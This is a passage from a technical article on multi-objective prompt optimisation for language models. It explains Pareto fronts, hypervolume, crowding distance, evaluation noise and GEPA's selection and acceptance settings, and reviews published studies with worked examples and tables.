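| Part of the area | Width × height | Area |
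|---|---|---|
| Below P1 | 0.30 × 0.20 | 0.0600 |
| Added by P2, above P1's compliance | 0.24 × 0.09 | 0.0216 |
| Added by P4, above P2's compliance | 0.16 × 0.16 | 0.0256 |
| **Total** | | **0.1072** |

The seed prompt alone would give an area of 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.048, so optimisation has more than doubled the area. A new prompt increases the area only if it joins the Pareto front.

The reference point is arbitrary, and it affects how much each prompt appears to contribute. From (0.5, 0.5), removing P1 would reduce the area by 0.0120 and removing P2 would reduce it by 0.0072. From (0.6, 0.6), removing P1 would reduce the area by only 0.0060, so P2 would appear to contribute more. Zhao and colleagues warn that an optimiser that maximises hypervolume can inherit this bias. Hypervolume is useful for comparing two searches from the same reference point, but an operator can't use it to decide which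 prompt to deploy.

An optimiser that works with a front also has to select which prompts to keep for further rewriting. Many use NSGA-II, a standard search algorithm that sorts candidates into successive fronts. In the example, it would place P1, P2 and P4 on the first front. Once those are removed, none of P0, P3 and P5 dominates another, so these three form the second front.

If a front has more prompts than the optimiser can keep, NSGA-II uses *crowding distance* to choose among them. For prompt $i$, this is

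$$\text{CD}_i = \sum_{j} \frac{f_j(i^+) - f_j(i^-)}{f_j^{\max} - f_j^{\min}},$$

where $f_j$ is the $j$-th score, $i^+$ and $i^-$ are the prompt's neighbours on either side when the front is sorted by that score, and the denominator is the score's range on the front. A small value means that similar prompts lie close by. The prompts at the two ends have a neighbour on only one side, and NSGA-II treats their distance as infinite so that it keeps them.

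Suppose the optimiser finds another prompt, P6, with scores of 0.75 and 0.78. It joins the front close to P2. Its neighbours are P1 and P2, so its crowding distance is 0.06/0.14 + 0.09/0.25 = 0.79. P2's neighbours are now P6 and P4, so its crowding distance is 0.09/0.14 + 0.17/0.25 = 1.32. If there is room for only three prompts, NSGA-II drops P6 because it has the smallest crowding distance. Without such a rule, an optimiser could fill its pool with near-copies of one prompt and stop exploring the rest of the trade-off.

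### How much of a front is noise?

So far the example has treated the scores as exact, but they are estimates from a sample of test items. If each of $n$ items either passes or fails, the standard error of a compliance score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{K(1-K)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of P2's score of 0.79 on 150 items is about 0.033, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.85. P2 is ahead of P3 by only 0.02 on compliance and 0.04 on correctness. Even if these gaps were exact, a new test of each prompt on its own 150 items would show P2 dominating P3 only about half the time, assuming errors in the two scores are unrelated. The difference between P1 and P4 is much more reliable, at nearly 3 standard errors for correctness and 6 for compliance.

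Running the same test twice doesn't measure this uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which arises because another sample of questions would be easier or harder. Han and Kim's noise floor reflects only prediction noise, because both runs used the same questions.

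A *paired comparison* reduces data noise by testing both prompts on the same items and looking only at those where they differ. Suppose P2 passes 119 of the 150 items and P3 passes 116. They might disagree on nine items, six in favour of P2 and three in favour of P3. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{9 - 3^2/150}}{150} \approx 0.020,$$

compared with 0.048 for separate sets of items. The gap of 0.02 is still only one standard error. If the rate of disagreement stayed the same, the operator would need about 570 shared items to establish a gap of this size at the usual 5% level. With separate items, it would take about 3,300 for each prompt.

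Pairing may help less than this in practice. In Wang's comparisons of different models, the paired standard error was usually about as large as the standard error of a single score. On a set of 164 programming questions, two models with accuracy around 50% had to differ by about 11 points to be told apart without pairing, and by about 8 with it. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Two versions of a prompt for the same model will probably behave more alike than two different models, so pairing should help more there.

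Comparing many prompts also produces false positives. Six prompts form 15 pairs, so two scores give 30 comparisons. At the 5% level, one or two would look significant even if all six prompts were identical. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes tests that account for this and for related items, such as several questions about the same passage. A prompt tends to pass or fail such questions together, so 150 of them provide less information than 150 unrelated ones.

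Selection also favours prompts that scored well by luck. If ten prompts each had a true correctness of 0.70 and independent errors, the highest score among them on a 150-item test would average about 0.76. A lucky result on either score can put a prompt on the Pareto front. The remedy is to retest the selected prompts on *held-out* items, which the optimiser has not used.

Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, did this for an optimiser that trades accuracy against running costs, with 300 items for optimisation and 500 held out. They used a measure called the *approximation gap*. Suppose that the three prompts on the example's front get these scores on held-out items:

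| Prompt | Correctness, first test → held-out | Compliance, first test → held-out |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| P2 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| P4 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.95 → 0.93 |

P4 now dominates P2. The optimistic front contains only the prompts that are still undominated, P1 and P4, and has a hypervolume of 0.103. The pessimistic front leaves out any prompt that dominates another, so it contains P1 and P2 and has a hypervolume of 0.071. The approximation gap is the difference, 0.032. A large gap means that a prompt chosen from the original front may perform poorly. In Büssing and colleagues' tests the gaps were mostly small, so noise doesn't always make a front unreliable. The larger gaps occurred on a news-sorting task where optimisation had little effect and on a programming task.

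When testing is limited, it makes sense to focus it on prompts whose results are close. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used methods that choose which prompt to test next based on the results so far. On two summarisation tasks, these methods recovered over 90% of the true front's hypervolume, while simpler ones recovered between 80% and about 85%. In the example, testing P1 against P4 again would have little value, but P3 should stay in the pool until more data separates it from P2.

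### Why not give every requirement its own score?

The company could avoid averaging its four requirements by scoring each one separately, which would make five scores including correctness. Averaging would then no longer hide a prompt's low score on one requirement, but almost every prompt would stay on the Pareto front.

To dominate another prompt, a prompt has to be at least as good on every score, which becomes less likely with each score added. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the scores are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two random prompts dominates the other is $1/2^{m-1}$ for $m$ scores, or 1 in 2 for two scores and 1 in 16 for five. Among six random prompts, an average of 2.5 would be on the Pareto front with two scores and 5.3 with five.

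Noise makes this worse. Suppose that P1 and P5 have the following pass rates, which average to the compliance scores in the example:

| Prompt | Format | Citations | Abstention | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| P5 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

P1 is more accurate and better on three of the four requirements, but it no longer dominates P5 because P5 abstains slightly more often. If the test set has 50 unanswerable questions, the two differ on abstention by a single output, so one lucky output is enough to put P5 back on the Pareto front.

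Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide to the AlphaEvolve system for evolving computer programs, recommends using no more than three to five measures for this reason. It warns that with too many, the search spends most of its time on candidates that excel at something trivial or noisy. It also reports, without giving figures, that using separate scores for five benchmarks could cause overfitting to some of them, while using only their sum worked better on new benchmarks.

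The formula overstates how rare dominance is when scores rise and fall together. In Han and Kim's tests with the short output limit, citations, abstention and length mostly failed together, so splitting them into separate scores would have added few prompts to the front. Allmendinger and colleagues also note that dominance is even rarer than the formula suggests when scores conflict.

A workable compromise for the company is to build the front from correctness and one average over requirements, then check the four separate pass rates of the few prompts on it. If one of those prompts never abstains, the company can see this in its abstention pass rate and reject it. If abstention is essential, the company should probably set a fixed limit for it instead of including it in the average.

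## What does GEPA's "Pareto" selection keep, and what does it miss?

GEPA builds its Pareto front over individual test items, so a prompt stays on the front if it does better than the others on some of them. This helps the search avoid dead ends, but it doesn't protect a second goal unless the operator includes that goal in the scoring. The GEPA library now has options for several goals, though one of these options drops balanced prompts such as P2 in the six-prompt example.

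### One round of the search

Agrawal and colleagues divide the example items into a *feedback set*, which GEPA uses to rewrite prompts, and a *validation set*, which it uses to compare them. GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the seed prompt, scores it on every validation item, and then repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** GEPA picks a prompt from the pool.
2. **Run a minibatch.** The task model answers a few feedback items (three in the paper's experiments) under the parent prompt. The grader returns a score and written comments for each answer.
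3. **Reflect.** A language model reads the parent prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the comments, and writes a new version, called the child.
4. **Test the child.** The task model answers the same minibatch under the child prompt. GEPA discards the child unless its score is higher than the parent's.
5. **Score it in full.** A child that passes joins the pool, and GEPA records its score on every validation item.

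When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

In a system with several prompts, GEPA rewrites one per round. It can also merge two versions of the system whose improvements are in different prompts. Merging requires more than one prompt, so an operator with a single system prompt can't use it.

GEPA uses most of its budget for validation. With Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, it used 300 validation items and about 6,900 runs of the system, so its pool could hold at most 22 prompts.

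### A front over test items

To choose a parent, GEPA finds the best score on each validation item and lists every prompt that reached it. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates across the items, and picks one of the rest at random. If $s_i(p)$ is the score of prompt $p$ on item $i$, the chance of picking $p$ is

$$\Pr(p) = \frac{f(p)}{\sum_q f(q)}, \qquad f(p) = \text{number of items } i \text{ where } s_i(p) = \max_q s_i(q).$$

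Here is an invented example with three prompts and five questions:

| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average | Items with the best score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | 4/7 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 3/7 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | – | 0 (A dominates it) |

B and C have the same average, but only B can become a parent, because it solves Q4 and A doesn't. B may contain useful advice that A lacks, and a child of B could keep that advice while fixing B's faults. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) likewise describes a selector in which a prompt that does best on some items can become a parent without having the highest average.

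If the score measures only correctness, compliance does not affect which prompts GEPA keeps. A prompt that solves Q4 stays on the Pareto front even if it breaks every format rule, while a prompt that follows every rule but solves nothing new may drop out.

### Does the per-item front find better prompts?

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule by changing only that part of GEPA. A greedy version always rewrote the prompt with the highest average, and a beam search kept the four prompts with the highest averages. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B:

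| Parent selection | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| Per-item front | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

IFBench tests whether a system follows checkable instructions, such as using a word at least three times. HoVer tests whether a system finds the documents needed to check a claim, and PUPA is a privacy task.

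Selecting from the per-item front gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for greedy selection and 5.1 for beam search. In one search the paper illustrates, greedy selection found a better prompt immediately, then used the rest of its budget without improving on it.

IFBench is the closest of the tasks to a test of instruction compliance, and greedy selection left it 6.5 points below the unoptimised system. The training items used different kinds of instruction from the test items, so the greedy search may have learned rules that didn't carry over. The per-item front doesn't reliably prevent such a drop. When the researchers added merging to GEPA and kept the same front, the IFBench score fell to 28.23, lower than with greedy selection. The scores have no error margins, so the average advantage over all four tasks is better evidence than the gap on any one task.

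The ablation supports using the per-item front for search. It doesn't test a trade-off between goals, because GEPA optimised a single score on each task.

GEPA's gains also depend on how much a better prompt can add. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two recent open models, starting from one-line prompts. On 250 competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. On 500 HotpotQA questions, neither model improved. DeepSeek's score for word overlap with the reference answers fell from 81.5% to 80.9%, which could be chance, and the Qwen run returned the seed prompt unchanged. In the GEPA paper's version of HotpotQA, the system had to find the documents itself and started from 42%, so there was more room for a better prompt to help.

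In a short search, the selection rule may hardly matter. DeepSeek's maths run added only three new prompts to the pool. The winner's parent had the highest average at the time, so a greedy search could have followed the same path. Another prompt averaged 0.912 on validation, just below the winner's 0.9185. GEPA kept it on the Pareto front because it did better on some problems, but the search ended before it led to a better prompt.

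### Four kinds of front in the library

The current library can also build its front from several scores. It gives each thing that a prompt can be best at a *key*, and selects parents in proportion to the number of keys on which they have the best score. The user chooses the keys with a setting called `frontier_type`. According to GEPA's *optimize*, the reference page for the main function, the default is still one key per item. For a company with 150 validation items and two scores, the options are:

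| Frontier type | What a prompt must be best on | Number of keys | Can P2 become a parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `instance` | one item, by the main score | 150 | yes, if it is best on an item |
| `objective` | the average for one goal | 2 | no |
| `hybrid` | either of the above | 152 | yes, if it is best on an item |
| `cartesian` | one goal on one item | 300 | yes, if it is best on either goal for an item |

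With `objective`, P1 has the best correctness score (0.80) and P4 has the best compliance score (0.95), so GEPA selects each of them half the time. P2 scores 0.74 on correctness and 0.79 on compliance. Because it is best on neither, it can never become a parent, even though no other prompt dominates it.

GEPA's *Candidate Selection Strategies*, a guide to these settings, has a similar example. A prompt that scores 0.80 for accuracy and 0.70 for speed loses its place to two specialists, one scoring 0.95 for accuracy and 0.30 for speed, the other 0.50 and 0.90. The guide presents this as a deliberate design that takes little computation and works well when there are many keys. Two goals give only two keys, so an operator who chooses `objective` because it sounds like ordinary Pareto selection will get a much narrower selection.

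Adding goals puts more prompts on a true Pareto front, but with five scores `objective` would keep at most five prompts unless some tied for the best score.

The other settings give P2 a chance of being selected, but each has a weakness. With `instance`, compliance counts only if it is part of the main score. With `hybrid`, the two goals account for only 2 of the 152 keys, so the items still determine most of the selection.

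With `cartesian`, every item has a correctness key and a compliance key, which gives P2 the most opportunities. But GEPA counts these keys separately, so a right answer on one item and a compliant output on another count as much as one output that is both. An operator who needs both in the same output could keep `instance` and give an output 1 point only if it is right and passes every check.

### Keeping balanced prompts as parents

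The guide includes code for a custom selector, `NonDominatedSelector`, and recommends it for searches with only a few goals. The selector compares the prompts' average scores by true dominance and chooses at random among those that no other prompt dominates. In the example, P1, P2 and P4 would each have a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

This selector loses some of the variety that the per-item front preserves. If another prompt beats B on both averages, B drops out, even if B is the only prompt that solves Q4. Two near-copies are also together twice as likely to be selected as one distinct prompt. GEPA suggests adding per-item scores or crowding distance to deal with this, but the user has to write that code.

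P2 is worth keeping only if rewriting it produces useful prompts that rewriting P1 or P4 would not. We can't tell this in advance from P2's scores, which is a reason to try rewriting it at least a few times.

### A single score decides whether a child survives

Choosing P2 as a parent helps little if GEPA then rejects its useful children. GEPA's *Acceptance Criterion* explains that, by default, a child enters the pool only if its total minibatch score is strictly higher than its parent's. This test uses the main score, whatever the frontier type.

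Suppose the main score is correctness. Under the parent prompt, the model answers two of three questions correctly but puts a preamble before every JSON object. A child prompt that produces the same answers without the preambles also scores 2, so GEPA discards it without evaluating it on the validation set. The child therefore can't enter the frontier, whatever the frontier type.

If the main score were the average of correctness and compliance, this child would pass. But a child that removed the preambles and lost one right answer might not. If each of the parent's outputs passes two of three applicable checks, the totals are

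$$\text{parent: } \frac{2 + 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{2} = 2, \qquad \text{child: } \frac{1 + 3 \times 1}{2} = 2,$$

and GEPA rejects a tie.

The user can change this rule. A built-in option, `improvement_or_equal`, accepts ties. The documentation also has code for a custom rule that accepts a child if its total for any one goal rises. That rule would accept both of these children, but also one that fixes a single format error and gets all three answers wrong. Every accepted child requires a full validation run, which is 150 outputs for the company, so a looser rule allows fewer rewrites within the same budget.

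A minibatch of three items is weak evidence under any rule. Chen and colleagues looked at 458 child prompts that had passed this test in runs of GEPA and several variants, on two sets of maths problems and on IFBench. Only 233 of them (51%) beat their parents on the full validation set, and 171 did worse. With default GEPA, 85 of 150 (57%) beat their parents. A child's gain on the minibatch was barely correlated with its gain on the full set (about 0.08).

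The test may still be worthwhile, because the children it rejected could have been worse on average. But a small gain in compliance is unlikely to show up reliably in three outputs. For a rule such as UNANSWERABLE, which applies to a tenth of the questions, about 73% of random minibatches would contain no question it applies to ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$).

### PUPA: two goals in one score

In PUPA, one of the six tasks in the GEPA paper, a trusted model receives a user's private request, writes a safer version of it for an outside model, and uses the reply to answer the user. The answer should be good and the request to the outside model should not reveal personal details such as names, but these two goals can conflict.

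DSPy's *Tutorial* contains the code for a PUPA metric. (DSPy is a library for building and optimising programs that call language models.) The score for each request is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{quality} + (1 - \text{leakage})}{2}.$$

Quality is 1 if a judge model rates the answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 if not. Leakage is the share of the listed personal details that reach the outside model. The model that rewrites the prompt receives both numbers in the written feedback, with a request to improve each, but selection uses only the average.

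GEPA did well on the combined score in the paper:

| Optimiser | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.82 | 78.57 |
| MIPROv2 | 81.55 | 83.37 |
| TextGrad | – | 85.68 |
| GEPA | 91.85 | 94.47 |
| GEPA with merging | 86.26 | 96.46 |

In the tutorial, a single rewrite raised the average on 214 test requests from 76.5% to 86.1%.

But the average doesn't show which goal improved. If the paper weighted the goals equally, as the tutorial does, GPT-4.1 mini could have gone from 57% quality with no leaks (a score of 78.57) to perfect quality with 11% of the personal details leaked (94.47). The published gain therefore doesn't rule out a loss of privacy. Both goals more likely improved, since the feedback was aimed at improving both, but an operator who cares about privacy would need to see the two scores separately.

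The per-item front can't separate the goals either. A useless answer that leaks nothing and a good answer that leaks every detail both score 0.5, so a child prompt that replaces one with the other ties with its parent on that item. In the tutorial's log, dozens of the 225 validation items have a score of exactly 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also report PUPA as one average. Their version of GEPA can replace one item in each minibatch with one that targets the parent's weaknesses. It scored 85.90% on the validation set, compared with 84.64% for default GEPA, but the average does not show whether the gain was in quality or privacy.

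Giummarra and colleagues also gave GEPA a blended score, with a 20% weight on format, but they reported the components separately. On maths, DeepSeek's format compliance rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, and its accuracy rose too. The optimised prompt asked for only the final answer, in a box and written as an exact value, which suited both the format check and the grader. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that met the format rule (not empty, and at most 120 characters) fell from 97.2% to 94.0%, while exact match rose slightly from 67.2% to 68.0%. Including compliance in the score therefore did not guarantee that compliance would be maintained on new items.

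### Getting the whole front out of GEPA

At the end of a run, GEPA still recommends one prompt. According to its current documentation, `best_candidate` is the prompt with the highest average main score on the validation set. In the six-prompt example, that is P1 if the main score is correctness, or P4 if it is the plain average of the two scores (0.805, against 0.765 for P2). `NonDominatedSelector` doesn't change this rule, because it only chooses parents.

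The results also include an `objective_pareto_front` field, but it holds only the best value for each goal. In the example, it would contain 0.80 for correctness and 0.95 for compliance, a combination that no prompt achieves. A related field lists the prompts that reached those values, P1 and P4, and again leaves out P2.

To obtain the whole front, the user has to:

1. Write an evaluator that returns correctness and compliance as separate scores alongside the main score, with higher values meaning better results.
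2. Take all the prompts from `candidates` after the run, and their average for each goal from `val_aggregate_subscores`.
3. Remove every prompt that another one dominates.
4. Test the remaining prompts again on held-out items.

It takes more work through DSPy's wrapper for GEPA. The user must set `track_stats=True` to get the other prompts as well as the winner. The wrapper's metric returns one score for each output, so the user must then rerun those prompts with separate checks for correctness and compliance.

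In both cases, the front can contain only prompts that passed the acceptance test. If GEPA discarded the child without preambles, the user can't recover it by sorting the results afterwards.

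## Does searching with several scores find better prompts?

Searching with several scores usually gives the operator a wider choice of prompts, but the most accurate of them is about as accurate as the prompt an ordinary search finds. Almost all the evidence comes from tests that trade accuracy against a prompt's length or running cost. No published test seems to use compliance with an operator's instructions as a separate score. Büssing and colleagues review earlier methods whose goals include length, fluency, security, style and emotion, but not compliance.

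Length is much easier to optimise as a second score than compliance. An optimiser can count the tokens in a prompt without running the model, and deleting a sentence always shortens the prompt. To measure compliance, the optimiser has to run the model and check its outputs, and no edit is certain to raise the score.

### A wider choice with similar accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested whether dominance guides a search better than a combined score. Their optimiser, ParetoPrompt, trains a small language model to write prompts and compares those prompts in pairs. If one prompt dominates the other, training makes the model more likely to write the better one. If neither dominates, training keeps the two about equally likely, so the search keeps exploring both ends of the front.

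The first test scored each prompt on how grammatical it was and how accurately a model classified texts with it. On four datasets, ParetoPrompt's hypervolume was 3 to 8 points higher than that of a similar method trained on the sum of the two scores. A method trained on hypervolume itself did about as well as ParetoPrompt on two of the four. The second test used three scores to judge prompts for rewriting negative restaurant reviews as positive ones. ParetoPrompt reached a hypervolume of 2,406, compared with 572 for the method trained on the sum and 1,838 for InstOptima, a 2023 method that combines NSGA-II with rewriting by a language model.

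These results are weak evidence about system prompts. The task models were small and old, and the prompts in the classification test were only five tokens long, too short to contain an operator's requirements.

Büssing and colleagues used newer models and full-length prompts. Their optimiser, MO-CAPO, searches for prompts that are accurate and cheap to run, with cost measured as the market price of the input and output tokens. To score a front, they took 500 random weightings of accuracy and cost, used the optimisation items to pick the best prompt for each weighting, and tested that prompt on held-out items. MO-CAPO did best in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task, a version of NSGA-II in 3, and the unoptimised prompts in 1.

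Both optimisers select by dominance, so this result doesn't establish that dominance works better than a single score. MO-CAPO's main advantage is that it needed fewer test items per prompt, about 90 instead of 300. It stops testing a new prompt if the most similar prompt on the front dominates it on the items tried so far. On the same budget, it could try up to 5.7 times as many prompts.

MO-CAPO's most accurate prompts did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of the single-score optimisers GEPA and CAPO (an earlier optimiser with a fixed penalty for length). Operators therefore also got a range of cheaper prompts, without clearly losing accuracy in the most accurate ones. *MOPO* (2025) reports a similarly small loss for text that should express emotions. Searching over three emotion scores at once lowered any one of them by 1 to 2 points, compared with optimising that score alone.

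Weighted sums tend to find a narrower range of prompts. *CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimiser of the same name on six classification and reasoning tasks, scoring prompts on accuracy and length. Each weighted sum tested did well on the score it favoured and poorly on the other, while CRAFT kept both accurate prompts and short ones. CRAFT ranked first overall, and an equally weighted sum ranked third. But one-third of the ranking depended on the quality of the Pareto front, which favours an optimiser designed to keep one.

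A search over two scores can also improve both. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FRESCO*, optimised the instruction for a re-ranker, a model that sorts retrieved documents by how well they answer a question. One score covered questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football team, and the other covered questions about stable facts. These are the results for the original model and the four instructions on the front, where a higher score means that the right documents came nearer the top:

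| Instruction | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Front, first | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Front, second | 77.7 | 61.0 |
| Front, third | 72.5 | 61.5 |
| Front, fourth | 68.9 | 62.3 |

The second instruction gained 15 points on changing facts and lost nothing on stable ones. A trade-off appears only among the new instructions, where moving from the second to the fourth loses almost 9 points on changing facts and gains about 1 point on stable ones.

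### How many prompts should a search propose?

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) adds Pareto selection over accuracy, brevity and safety to a version of GEPA. The resulting method reached 39.3% accuracy on hard arithmetic problems with three new prompts per round and 55.6% with five. Singh concludes that three prompts are too similar for Pareto selection to work well and that five are enough.

The evidence for this threshold is weak. The figure for five candidates comes from only three runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. Five candidates also give any selection rule more to choose from, and Singh did not test ordinary selection with five.

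A bigger problem is that both searches made the seed prompt worse on average. It scored 62.4% without optimisation, and a fixed prompt written for this kind of problem scored 70.0%. The optimiser had only 30 training problems and probably learned advice that suited those problems and few others. The seed prompt had scored only about 33% on the training problems, so they may also have been harder than the test problems. An operator with so few examples should compare any optimised prompt with a good handwritten one before worrying about the size of the pool.

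### When feedback has to cover several goals

The most discouraging results come from *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026), which used TextGrad to improve the prompt of a judge model that rates news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. The score for each criterion was the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and human experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The seed prompt told the judge little more than to rate each summary from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

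The researchers tried five versions of TextGrad. Four produced a single prompt for all four criteria, handling the criteria separately at some steps (criticism, advice or rewriting) and together at others. The fifth produced a separate prompt for each criterion. The researchers ran each version with and without a gate that rejected any new prompt with larger errors on validation items.

With Qwen3 models, the search never beat the seed prompt in six of these 10 configurations. All six were among the eight that produced a shared prompt, and the other two of those eight gained only 0.012 and 0.007. With separate prompts and the gate, the average correlation rose by 0.031.

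The first of Darshan and Divekar's two explanations is that advice becomes vague when one model call has to cover every criterion. Another model rated how closely each piece of advice focused on a single criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10 when the call covered all four. Part of that drop is built into the measure, since advice about four criteria can't focus on one. But focused advice didn't solve the problem. With the gate on, the two shared-prompt versions that received it gained nothing, while the version that handled everything together gained 0.012.

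The second explanation is that good instructions interfere with each other once they share a prompt. The researchers merged the best instructions for the four criteria, taken from the separate runs, into one prompt. The average correlation fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below the seed prompt's 0.284. They attribute the drop to unequal length, because the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four. The interference looks real, but length alone doesn't explain it. Agreement on relevance was higher in the merged prompt than in the separate one (0.257 against 0.168), and the large loss was on consistency, which fell from 0.363 to 0.105.

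Results were much better with stronger models. With DeepSeek v4, all four shared-prompt versions improved, from about 0.38 to between 0.41 and 0.43. The separate prompts gained more, from 0.287 to 0.403, but still finished below every shared prompt. The failures with Qwen3 are therefore not a general limit on searching for several goals. The four criteria are all judgements about the same summary, so they may interfere with each other either more or less than correctness and a JSON formatting rule would.

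### Why selection can't repair poor proposals

A selection rule can only return a prompt that the optimiser has already written, so if every new prompt is worse than the seed, the best possible rule returns the seed. This is roughly what happened with Qwen3. Without the gate, the average correlation in one version fell from 0.283 to 0.184 within seven steps. With the gate, the scores stopped falling but mostly didn't rise.

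Suppose that each new prompt has a chance $q$ of beating the seed on both correctness and compliance. If the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ does so is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With 20 proposals, the chance that at least one is good is 33% if $q$ is 2% and 88% if $q$ is 10%. Better selection makes the operator more likely to find a good prompt if the pool contains one, but it doesn't add good prompts to the pool. The bandit methods of Li and colleagues have the same limit, because they choose among a given set of prompts.

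Selection indirectly affects the quality of new prompts because it determines which prompts the optimiser rewrites next. This is how GEPA's per-item front could produce better prompts than greedy selection with the same rewriting method. But selecting a good prompt to rewrite helps only if the proposing model can identify what to change.

Kumar and colleagues tested this directly. CRAFT has two sources of proposals: a *refiner*, which rewrites prompts to raise accuracy, and a *condenser*, which shortens them. The researchers removed one source at a time and left the Pareto selection unchanged. BeaverTails is a safety classification task, and GoEmotions is about labelling emotions in text. The token counts are for the shortest prompt that kept at least 95% of the seed prompt's score:

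| Source of proposals | BeaverTails, best score | BeaverTails, tokens | GoEmotions, best score | GoEmotions, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refiner only | 63.0 | 1,013 | 41.0 | 2,130 |
| Condenser only | 53.0 | 279 | 32.0 | 400 |
| Both | 63.0 | 512 | 37.0 | 563 |

The selection rule still favoured short prompts without the condenser, but there were few to choose from, and without the refiner there were no accurate prompts. Using both was a compromise on GoEmotions, where the refiner alone produced a prompt that scored 4 points higher. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps could be chance, but a fourfold difference in prompt length probably isn't.

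An operator's equivalent of the condenser would be a step that rewrites the prompt based only on broken requirements. If the model that rewrites the prompt is given only wrong answers, any improvement in the citations will be luck. An optimiser could alternate between the two kinds of feedback, or collect them separately and give the model both. In Darshan and Divekar's test, the second arrangement did best of all with DeepSeek v4, though only by a small margin.

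Even with such feedback, compliance may respond less readily than prompt length. When Büssing and colleagues removed the cost of input tokens from MO-CAPO's score, prompts became more than twice as long on maths problems and more than three times as long on a task of spotting subjective sentences. Removing the cost of output tokens lengthened outputs by only 1% and 39% on the same two tasks. The optimiser writes the prompt but influences the output only through those instructions, and compliance is a property of the output. That influence can still be strong, as Han and Kim showed for clean JSON with their in-loop gate.

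### Rewriting prompts for compliance alone

Adding compliance to a search is useful only if rewriting a prompt can raise it. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, found that rewriting can raise compliance in two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. They used 500 writing requests, each with a checklist of questions for a judge model, such as whether the output is a title.

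The largest gain came from simply adding the checklist to the prompt as explicit requirements, which raised average compliance from about 82% to 91.5%. This is partly because the models could now see the criteria that the judge would apply. An operator whose prompt already lists its requirements shouldn't expect the same gain.

The researchers then left the description of the task alone and rewrote only the list, for up to five rounds:

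1. The model writes three responses to the request.
2. The judge scores each response on each requirement.
3. A planning model decides which requirement to rephrase, split, merge or move.
4. An editing model makes the change.

This added about 5 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because the method keeps the highest-scoring version of the list and goes back to the original if none did better, so its reported compliance can't go down. The judge also agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 96% of the time.

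Keeping the task description fixed is a sensible way to protect it, but the experiment can't rule out that performance on the task fell, because the study reports one average over checklist questions about the answer's content and questions about its form. Each rewrite also served a single request, whereas an operator needs one list of requirements that works for thousands of different questions.

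### Compliance may be easier to improve than correctness

A system prompt may improve instruction following on most requests but help with some maths problems and hurt others. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with a small Qwen3 model. GEPA raised the model's score on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1%, but left its score on competition maths at about 47%. These results came from separate searches, so they don't measure a trade-off.

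To find out why, the researchers split the differences between prompts' scores into noise and real differences. For $N$ prompts, $K$ test items and $M$ answers to each item, the expected variance of the measured scores is

$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{v}{KM}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_N)}_{\text{real differences}}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the true success rate of prompt $n$ over all the items, and $v$ is the average of $s(1-s)$ over every pair of prompt and item, where $s$ is the chance that the model succeeds on that item under that prompt. More items or more answers reduce the noise, but more items can also shrink the real differences between prompts if different prompts do better on different items.

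An invented example with two prompts and two questions makes this clearer:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, prompt A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Correctness, prompt B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Compliance, prompt A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Compliance, prompt B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

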